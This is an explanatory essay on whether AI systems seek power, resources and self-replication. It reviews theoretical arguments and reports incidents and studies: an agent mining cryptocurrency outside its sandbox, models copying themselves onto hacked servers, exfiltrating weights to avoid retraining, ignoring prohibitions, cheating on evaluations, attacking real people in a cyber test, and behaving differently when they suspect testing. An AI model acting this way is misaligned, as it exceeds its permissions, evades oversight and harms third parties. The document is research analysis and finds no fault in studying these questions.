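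In the model, people can't join forces, which favours the AI. In practice, an AI stronger than any one person would still face the risk that people act together against it.

Gans's main result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs with goals of their own. To gain more power, a paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI designed to accumulate power. That AI would soon be the stronger of the two and would keep the resources for its own purpose, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it doesn't switch that AI on. It will still switch on an AI that only does research, because such an AI can't take anything from it.

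This argument cleverly turns the control problem against itself, but it fails if the AI can become more capable without changing its goal. Gans agrees that his result would not hold in that case and leaves open whether it is possible. Copying is an obvious way to do it, since a thousand exact copies of a paperclip AI could do much more than one and would presumably all want paperclips. Gans also considers a specialist that has to hand over everything it takes, but argues that it could never be certain it had gathered enough power, so it would keep using resources that the paperclip AI wanted.

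He concludes that an AI that can't seize resources has to trade for them, so its existence can't make people worse off. That is true of the people it trades with, at least if they understand the bargain, but the AI could still make others worse off by outbidding them for electricity, as in the power-grid example.

### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference that most agents would pursue resources because resources would be useful for most goals. Gallow argues that this doesn't follow, because pursuing something has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

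Gallow argues that anyone who assumes such costs would be small for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want.

Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random. These desires can concern what the agent does as well as how things turn out, so an agent might dislike pausing its calculation of the digits of pi to fight a war. For any single decision, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone.

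Gallow still finds that random desires favour some kinds of choice:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose options whose results are predictable. In an illustration with three options, it picks the most predictable one about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable one about 29 percent.

- In many situations it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that with new desires it would certainly choose tea, while with its present ones it could choose tea or coffee. Keeping them is better if either of two outcomes beats the third, which happens two times in three if all three are equally likely to be the best.

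- It is more likely to make choices that allow further choices later, for the same reason that Turner's agent goes to the hub.

An action that leaves an agent more choices can also be more dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same two options again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because far more of its possible plans begin with playing. He finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or greater intelligence.

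He also points out that an option can be more likely than the others and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

Gallow's argument is strong against the claim that we should expect disaster because we don't know an agent's goals. It is less informative about the agents companies will build, because their desires won't be random. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. That is more reassuring when the task is to fetch milk than when it is to increase a company's market share every year.

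Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One answer is that a step promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this leaves open what the step should be compared with. The same step can improve an agent's chances compared with doing nothing and worsen them compared with its best alternative.

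### From some power to all of it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad accepts that power is useful to many agents, but he separates the claim that agents will probably seek some power from the claim that they will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he likes being paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe needs the stronger claim, and he finds that the theorems don't establish it.

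Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, applies this to the model with regions. He finds it unsurprising that an agent that doesn't care about people would treat them badly, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But in the toy world, a designer sets how much weight the agent gives each region. The theorems give no reason to expect a low weight on people's region, and if the weight were high, the agent would move resources towards people.

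Thorstad also thinks the models treat the agent as a wise fool, clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider why it shouldn't. People have thought for centuries about when it is acceptable to sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, and designers could borrow their answers. For example, the agent could multiply the value of each plan by the probability that people would find it acceptable. A plan worth 1,000 points with a 1 percent chance of being acceptable would count for 10, while one worth 50 points with a 99 percent chance would count for 49.5. This wouldn't stop a plan worth a million points with a 1 percent chance, which would still count for 10,000. Thorstad's other suggestion, ignoring every plan whose probability falls below a threshold, would stop it, provided the agent estimated the probabilities honestly and accurately.

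Defenders of the stronger claim usually add that training produces misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. The known failures of training are real but small. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that a language model shows better judgment. When he gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

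The refusal shows that the model understood the problem, but not how it would act with a real opportunity. Thorstad's standard is also too high in one respect, because he asks whether a *wide range* of agents would seek catastrophic power, when a single model that companies had copied into millions of jobs could be enough. His criticism does not rule out the conditional claim that a strong enough agent that gives people very little weight will take what they need when doing so is useful to it.

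### Where power does predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks the critics have shown that earlier proofs fall short, but that the basic idea is right. Unlike the earlier theorems, his doesn't require the agent to collect rewards step by step or its world to consist of regions. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that leads to a finite number of outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

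At each branch, such an agent looks at everything it could still bring about from there. If *t* is a branch, its value is

u(t) = the highest expected utility of any strategy available from t.

If one branch offers everything that another does and more, it is at least as valuable to an agent, whatever the agent wants. In this sense Tarsney confirms that power is useful for almost any goal. But he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the goal. Owning a bank and owning a television station both give power, but the bank is more useful for building a bridge and the station for changing people's minds. In such cases, knowing that agents generally tend to seek power doesn't help predict what an agent will do.

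The difficulty shrinks as an option comes closer to giving an agent absolute power, because an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome would have little reason to choose a different option. Tarsney therefore expects the tendency to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of controlling almost everything. Bostrom was worried about these agents, so this result restores part of the original argument.

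The argument that goals lead a system to seek resources applies most clearly to an agent that cares only about results. An agent that also cares about how it gets them can't obtain every outcome by seizing power. If it wants a future in which it never staged a coup, for example, it can't get that future by staging one. Gallow's random desires include preferences about means, which explains much of the difference between his conclusions and Tarsney's. Whether training produces agents that also care about how they get results therefore matters more than either theorem.

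Tarsney doesn't defend the rest of the case for catastrophe. The case also requires that developers can't be confident they have removed the tendency before they deploy an agent, and he considers it unclear whether gaining that confidence will be hard.

### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires it. They argue that being rational about means requires an agent to do what its goals call for while it has them. An agent that gives up a goal therefore isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. For example, someone who stops wanting to be a doctor doesn't act irrationally by skipping the entrance exam.

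The objection works against the claim that rationality alone makes a machine protect its goal. But many goals concern the future. Omohundro's chess robot wants future games won, and it still wants this at the moment when it decides whether to let its owner rewrite its goal. A reply quoted on LessWrong's page about the paper expresses such preferences roughly as

expected value of V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …,

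where V₀ is what the agent values now and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the world later. An agent like this judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to keep them. The reply adds that people are roughly like this and that developers have no good plan for building very useful AI that isn't.

So whether a machine resists changes to its goal depends on what it values, which developers may be able to influence. The argument about timing doesn't directly apply to resource-seeking. An agent whose goal today is to make paperclips has a reason to buy steel today, even if it wouldn't resist a change of goal tomorrow.

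### What a model of extinction would need

None of these models can settle whether a goal would lead to human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would have this result. They take no position on whether it is true and ask what a model would have to contain to test the usual argument for it. They list these requirements:

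- The people who made the model must have tried to represent reality, at least roughly.

- Things that people care about, such as being alive, must consist of smaller parts. A model with one action called "help" and another called "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of telling a machine what they mean.

- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.

- Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity.

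- The agent must have some way round restrictions. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its own world, or use an effect that its designers didn't know about.

The hub with three end states contains no people and nothing to dismantle. In the toy world of bits, the agent can burn almost everything, but people's lives appear only if someone imagines that a pattern of bits represents them. The people in Gans's model can lose everything they own, but they can't die or defend one another. Each of these simplifications helps make the mathematics solvable. A perfect simulation of the Earth would meet all the requirements, but nobody could calculate the best strategy in it.

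Kovarik and colleagues worry that present scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, since the alternative to theory is to build increasingly powerful AI and see what happens. Their hypothesis, though, concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. They also suggest that researchers could split the question into parts that they can study with simpler models. One such part is whether an agent disables a restriction when this would help with its task, which researchers can test on systems too weak to threaten anyone.

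### What would settle the question for each design

The theorems come close to settling the question for a machine with a fixed goal. An engineer who could read its utility function would have to check whether gaining more resources ever stops increasing its utility, and whether harming people would reduce its utility by more than using their resources elsewhere would increase it. The remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will build such a machine and whether it will be powerful enough to take people's resources.

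Only experiments can show whether a reward-trained system seeks resources. Researchers could train systems in worlds that contain a spare resource, vary how far ahead the rewards extend, and measure how much of the resource the systems take. If the theory describes learned behaviour, longer horizons and better training should each lead systems to take more of the resource when it keeps more options open. If the amount stays flat as the systems improve, the theorems about optimal policies would be a poor guide to what trained systems do.

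Researchers could test language-model agents by giving the same agent one task with a clear end and another without one. In each case, they could offer the agent extra money or computing power that it has no permission to use, and see whether the agent takes it when there is good reason to think nobody will check. If the agent refused in both cases, and kept refusing as it became more capable, that would be strong evidence for Thorstad's view.

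For a brain emulation, the best starting evidence is the life of the person it copies. Observing the first emulations for a long time could then show whether that person's restraint lasts through centuries of experienced time and through edits that make the emulation more productive.

When firms and systems compete, researchers need to measure whether those that take the most resources also grow fastest, and whether laws or customers can reverse that advantage.

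Developers of a system that only makes predictions could compare forecasts they publish with forecasts on the same questions that they keep sealed. If the system can tell which forecasts will be published, and those lean further than the sealed ones towards outcomes that would bring it more computing power, it has acquired a goal its designers meant to leave out.

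## Do present AI systems seek resources or copy themselves?

In December 2025, the developers of a coding agent called ROME reported that it had mined cryptocurrency on their training servers without being asked to. This resembles Omohundro's 2008 prediction that a chess robot would look for money, but the details also allow other explanations.

### The ROME incident

ROME is a language-model agent that works on software by running commands, reading the results and trying again. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how they learned that ROME had got out of the sandbox.

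Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so the developers compared the alert times with their records of what the agent had been doing. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

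In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from a server to an outside address. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the developers' costs. No task prompt mentioned either activity, and the tasks didn't require them. The developers call both "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. In response, they built training examples that placed security traps in ordinary tasks and showed the agent acting safely.

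This is good evidence that the agent's own commands caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why it gave them. Mining would be resource-seeking in the full sense only if the coins helped with some other goal, and the developers describe no attempt to spend any. They don't report the number of episodes, what the agent wrote before the mining began, or whether episodes with mining earned more reward. More mundane explanations also fit. Records of hacked servers often contain mining software, so a model trained on many such records might reproduce the commands while trying things more or less at random. The agent might also have installed a compromised package for some ordinary purpose.

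If reward had reinforced mining, it should have become more common during training. The developers saw "no clear temporal pattern", which fits an occasional accident better than a growing habit, although firewall alerts are a crude measure of how often mining happened. The difference matters because an agent with a use for money would look for another way to get it once the firewall blocked mining.

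### Whether reinforcement learning makes it more common

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the kind of training matters by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning to achieve results with models tuned on human preferences. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, running extra copies, hacking, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer shows an instrumental goal that nobody requested. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: models trained by reinforcement learning may develop intermediate goals, such as copying themselves, while pursuing the goal they were given.

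But tuning on human preferences doesn't remove such answers. A contributor to a public collection of AI tests re-ran the benchmark, *InstrumentalEval*, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the judge found instrumental goals in 54 percent of its answers. The rate was 95 percent for evading shutdown, 85 percent for running copies and zero for deception. Scores for a single category can shift a lot, because some categories contain only 11 scenarios. In the category about appearing aligned, GPT-4o scored 64 percent with the original code and 36 percent in the re-run, a difference of three answers. The benchmark is better evidence about shutdown and copying than about resources, since none of its six categories is mainly about acquiring money, energy or land.

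Another weakness of comparing finished models is that they differ in much more than their training method. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this by testing a single open model, OLMo-3, at 16 points in its training. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

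| Stage of training (7-billion-parameter model) | Answers judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
| After tuning on preferences | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 12% | 5–20% |

The results at step 200 suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek instrumental goals, while the final model's results alone suggest the opposite. In this case, the score rose during the preference stage, which He and colleagues treat as the milder kind of training. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model also scored lower at the end of training, at 22 percent compared with 36 percent after imitating example answers.

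The exact figures are uncertain because the two judge models agreed on only 69 percent of answers on average, and 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model reasoned at greater length late in training, some of its answers may have ended before any plan appeared. The model was also rewarded for correct mathematics, which gave it little reason to acquire anything, whereas ROME was learning to use real computers over many steps. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always increases instrumental behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens when acquiring resources would help to earn the reward.

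### What one added sentence can do

Instructions can change these scores even more than training did in OLMo-3. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each InstrumentalEval prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be open about its actions and accept being overruled, and forbade things like deception, resisting shutdown and copying itself. For a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, the judge found instrumental goals in 81.69 percent of answers with the first ending and 2.82 percent (about two answers) with the second.

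Before the same model was trained to follow instructions, its rate fell much less, from 60 to 25 percent. This suggests that the training that makes a model useful also makes it easier to restrain. Larger versions did slightly better than smaller ones when the ending forbade the behaviour, but they differed by only a few answers, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into this.

Neither figure is the model's ordinary rate, because the experiment had no neutral ending to show what the model does when it isn't steered either way. But the result is evidence against the idea that a capable model must have a strong drive towards survival and resources that instructions can't change, at least for models of this size describing what they would do.

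This evidence is less reassuring about the people who give the instructions. A system doesn't need its own reason to seek resources if a person tells it to, and a customer can encourage this in the instructions as easily as forbid it. If the model is open, the developer can't take back the customer's copy.

### Copying on request

To copy itself, a language model needs to move its weights (the numbers set by training) and the software that runs them to another computer. METR's "rogue replication" threat model (2024) describes agents that copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, so that a growing population runs outside anyone's control. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which splits the ability to self-replicate into four parts: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there.

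AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with installing a copy on a machine and keeping access to it. The tasks are simplified versions of the real steps, and AISI considered success outside a laboratory unlikely at the time.

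Scores on separate steps can make the whole process look easier than it is. If each of the four parts had an independent 60 percent chance of success, a model would complete all four only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). Some reported scores also allow repeated attempts. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model can meet that standard on a task it completes only 7 percent of the time, because its chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 52 percent (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

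In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to both break into a server with a deliberate weakness and install a working copy of a model on it. The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model instead.

| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copy installed, in the remaining runs |
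|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% |

Both companies have released stronger models since, so the best rates are probably higher now. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that runs on a single data-centre processor, installed a copy of itself in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave it one prompt on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help.

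Breaking in was often easier than installing the copy. In the runs that it didn't refuse, Claude Opus 4.5 always got full control of the server and copied the weights 86 percent of the time, but it usually failed to get the copy running. The researchers gave the agents the server's address, left out the defences that companies normally use, and stored the login details where a real website rarely would. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find suitable servers itself. Few computers on the internet have processors that can run these models, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle.

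Whether such copies would spread depends on how many attempts each one gets. If a copy makes *n* attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *n* × *p* successors on average. With five attempts and a 33 percent chance of success, the average is 1.65 successors, and the tenth generation would have about 150 copies for each original. With a 6 percent chance, the average is 0.3, so the copies would soon die out. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, growth continues only while the average stays above one, and it would eventually fall as the copies used up the vulnerable machines.

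A copy could rent a computer instead of stealing one. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and about twice that to pay for a second copy too. Many people earn more than this online, but RepliBench tests short tasks and doesn't show whether any model can earn a steady income for months. Even with a steady income, a copy would still depend on the people who maintain the data centre.

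Researchers can also train a model to copy itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model, with 10,761 weights, trained to write a program that loads those weights, makes small random changes to them and saves the result as a new model. The experiment is useful for studying how copied models might evolve, but because the model was trained to copy itself, the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary models tend to do so.

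### Copying without a request

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents copy themselves when the task doesn't mention copying. They ran 21 models as services on a cluster, which is a group of computers. An agent could start more copies of its service there with an ordinary management command. In one job, too many requests arrived and the agent had to bring the service back to normal. In another, an automatic process kept closing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each model did each job ten times.

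More than half of the models tended to make more copies of themselves than they needed, but which models did so depended on the job. Qwen-2.5-72B made too many in every trial when it was overloaded and in none when its copies were disappearing. Claude Sonnet 4 made no excess copies when it was overloaded, but made too many in 90 percent of trials when its copies were disappearing. A model with a general drive to reproduce would presumably have made too many in both jobs.

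The researchers call this copying spontaneous, but a human engineer would also start extra copies of an overloaded service. An agent that makes too many may have misjudged how many the job needs. When the agent used a commercial model such as Claude, it copied only its own service. The model still ran on its company's servers, so the company could have stopped every copy at once.

A variation on the first job is more informative, because the researchers told the agent not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent. But one version of Qwen3-32B still made copies in 90 percent. When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose to 30 percent. They treat this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override a rule, but the increase was only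 one more trial out of ten. It is more worrying that Qwen3-32B so often violated a plain prohibition.

Another experiment gave a model a stronger reason to copy itself. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), cited by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. This shows that a model can copy itself to protect its present behaviour, but the researchers had to create the conflict first. By December 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its evaluations, even though models' ability to do so had grown more than tenfold.

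### Going outside the limits

Agents have more often broken rules while pursuing a task somebody gave them. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made a hacking task impossible. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the computers that ran the test. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The reason for this behavior is easier to infer than in ROME's case, because getting into those computers could have helped the model pass.

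For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found the same tendency. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR wrote that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". 80,000 Hours suggests that agents cheat because training has rewarded them for appearing to solve problems by any available means, and that an agent might take extra computing power for the same reason. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* supports part of this explanation with experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their rewards without being told about them.

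The most serious published case comes from a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

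AISI later replayed the situation and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet the model often answered that attacking such a person would be harmful when AISI asked about it separately. This mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is a serious problem for InstrumentalEval and any other test that relies on what a model writes about a situation, including Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer.

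In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Later models have done much better at staying within bounds. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports the company's finding that its newest model is less likely to leave a sandbox. Help Net Security (November 2026) gives the rates at which three models used files or login details from outside a deliberately weakened one:

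- Claude Mythos 5: 39 percent of scenarios
- Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3 percent
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1 percent

The improvement matters beyond the small group of customers with access to Mythos, because Fable, which is open to all users, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But 3 percent is still high for a system that works all day. An agent that met ten such opportunities would have about a 27 percent chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.969¹⁰), if they were independent and as tempting as those in the test.

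OpenAI also had a containment failure in the autumn. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a research model gained limited internet access, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its most advanced training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Gaining internet access doesn't necessarily mean the model tried to acquire anything or copy itself. But the episode is relevant to the fifth step of the scenario, whether people would stop a system in time, because OpenAI noticed the problem and was willing to halt expensive work for 11 days.

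### When a model suspects a test

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If such suspicion makes a model behave better, as Christiano warns it might, the tests will overstate how safely it ordinarily behaves.

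Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of breaking the rules in those, and *b* its rate in the others. The researchers observe

rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, so *a* is zero. If it suspects half of the scenarios, an observed rate of 3.1 percent means it breaks the rules in 6.2 percent of the others. If it suspects 96 percent of them, the same observed rate means it breaks the rules in 78 percent of the others. That is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because AISI's figure comes from a different test and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, its true rate is 3.1 percent, and we can't tell from the observed rate which of these cases applies.

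A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated can also look worse than it is, because it may see no harm in attacking a fake company. AISI's replays count against this explanation for Mythos 5, because the attacks continued after the model was told that the target was real, though it may not have believed this.

The fall from 39 to about 3 percent could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Opus 5.5 has almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 mentions suspecting a test more often than other recent models do. This is only weak evidence for better behaviour, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

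### What would settle the question

An experiment could test whether mining like ROME's is resource-seeking. Researchers could train several copies of one agent in an isolated world with a currency that the copies can mine but that has no value outside it. Only half of the copies would be able to spend the currency, which would buy them extra time to finish a task. If mining spread only among those copies, they would have learned to seek money to help them finish the task. If it appeared equally often in both groups, imitation or chance would be a better explanation.

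Tests of self-copying should include an instruction that encourages copying, one that forbids it, and a neutral one. The neutral result would be the closest measure of the agent's own tendency to copy itself, and the difference between the other two would show how much a developer or a criminal could change that behavior. The tests should also require the agent to carry out the whole process, because scores for written plans and for separate steps have both been poor predictors of what agents do in real tasks.

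The most convincing evidence would come from ordinary work, where a model has little reason to suspect a test. Companies already have records of very many agent sessions. They would need to report how many sessions they examined and how many incidents they found, because one case of mining in a hundred sessions implies a much higher rate than one in a million. If a company checked 3 million sessions with a reliable method and found no attempt to acquire unauthorised resources, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. A billion sessions could still include up to a thousand attempts at that rate.

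The trend in attempts would matter more than any single count. If attempts stayed this rare while agents took on longer tasks with wider permissions, the claim that training tends to produce systems that seek resources would become hard to defend. If attempts became more common despite companies' efforts to train them away, the early theorists' claims would seem much more accurate for the systems people are building.

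## Can machines keep themselves running without people?

A language-model agent that copies itself onto a rented server still depends on the people who repair the server and run the power station that powers it. In the takeover stories, the AI has to end this dependence before it can remove people.

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI that could go on making more copies of itself "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Meeting this definition depends on what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle. An AI that knew how to run a power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did the work there and no robots could replace them.

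### From repairs to mines

If everybody died tonight, most power stations would stop within days, because nobody would deliver fuel or restart equipment that had tripped. An AI would need robots on site to do both. It would also need spare parts for the stations, cables and robots, and eventually new chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that processors in data centres last about five to seven years.

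To grow, the AI would have to do more than repair its equipment. Cotra expects it to start by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. Over longer periods, the AI would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with its own pollution and protect its equipment from geomagnetic storms.

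In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to keep itself running without people. He concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century starting from today's technology, though human help could speed this up a great deal. The estimate comes from asking several language models how hard each technology would be, so it is weak evidence about dates. The list is more useful, because an AI that lacked even one essential item might not last.

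Engineers have studied self-copying machines since the 1940s. John von Neumann worked out the logic. His machine contains a description of itself, a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier. The constructor builds a new machine, and the copier gives it a copy of the description without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a, complete picture of itself, which would make it endless. But von Neumann assumed a supply of ready-made parts, which is the hardest thing to arrange in practice.

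In 1980, a NASA study group designed a lunar factory that would start as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, dig up the Moon's soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. The group estimated that the factory might make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass. The rest, which it called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microchips and precision bearings. At 96 percent, each new factory would need four tonnes of imports. Ten years of doubling would produce 1,024 factories, but they would all stop multiplying if Earth stopped sending chips. Machines can therefore multiply very fast while still depending on whoever supplies the last few percent of their parts.

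### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, debate how soon machines could do without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

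Much of their disagreement concerns hands. Lee points out that robots can dance fairly easily but have trouble picking up something fragile with exactly the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and robots have nothing as good. Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, agrees with Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the billions investors are spending on training won't make present humanoids dexterous. As the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, summarises his argument, robots lack the sensors that would record what a skilled hand feels, so there is little suitable data to train them on. The essay appeared in September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'*).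 Brooks has also predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that crude hands can do a great deal under good control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Robots could also do many jobs without hands if engineers mounted tools directly on their arms. This argument is convincing for new factories designed around robots, but less so for repairs to existing equipment built for human fingers. The amputee example is also limited because an amputee with a hook usually has another hand to work with.

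Binder also describes recent progress that gives Cotra's view some support. Language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, which is impressive for general-purpose systems. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift and failed with only 1 percent of them would still leave ten failures, which a self-sufficient population would have to sort out without people.

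Lee's other main concern about robots' bodies is durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he thinks maintenance costs may be part of the reason.

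The effect of frequent breakdowns depends on how much labour each repair takes. If a robot breaks down after every 150 hours of work and other robots need 15 hours to repair it, including making the spare part, the robots spend a tenth of their labour on repairs. If a repair takes 150 hours, they have no labour left for anything else. Lee agrees that an AI could keep repairing and replacing a thousand robots even if each broke down weekly, but he thinks it would need far more than a thousand.

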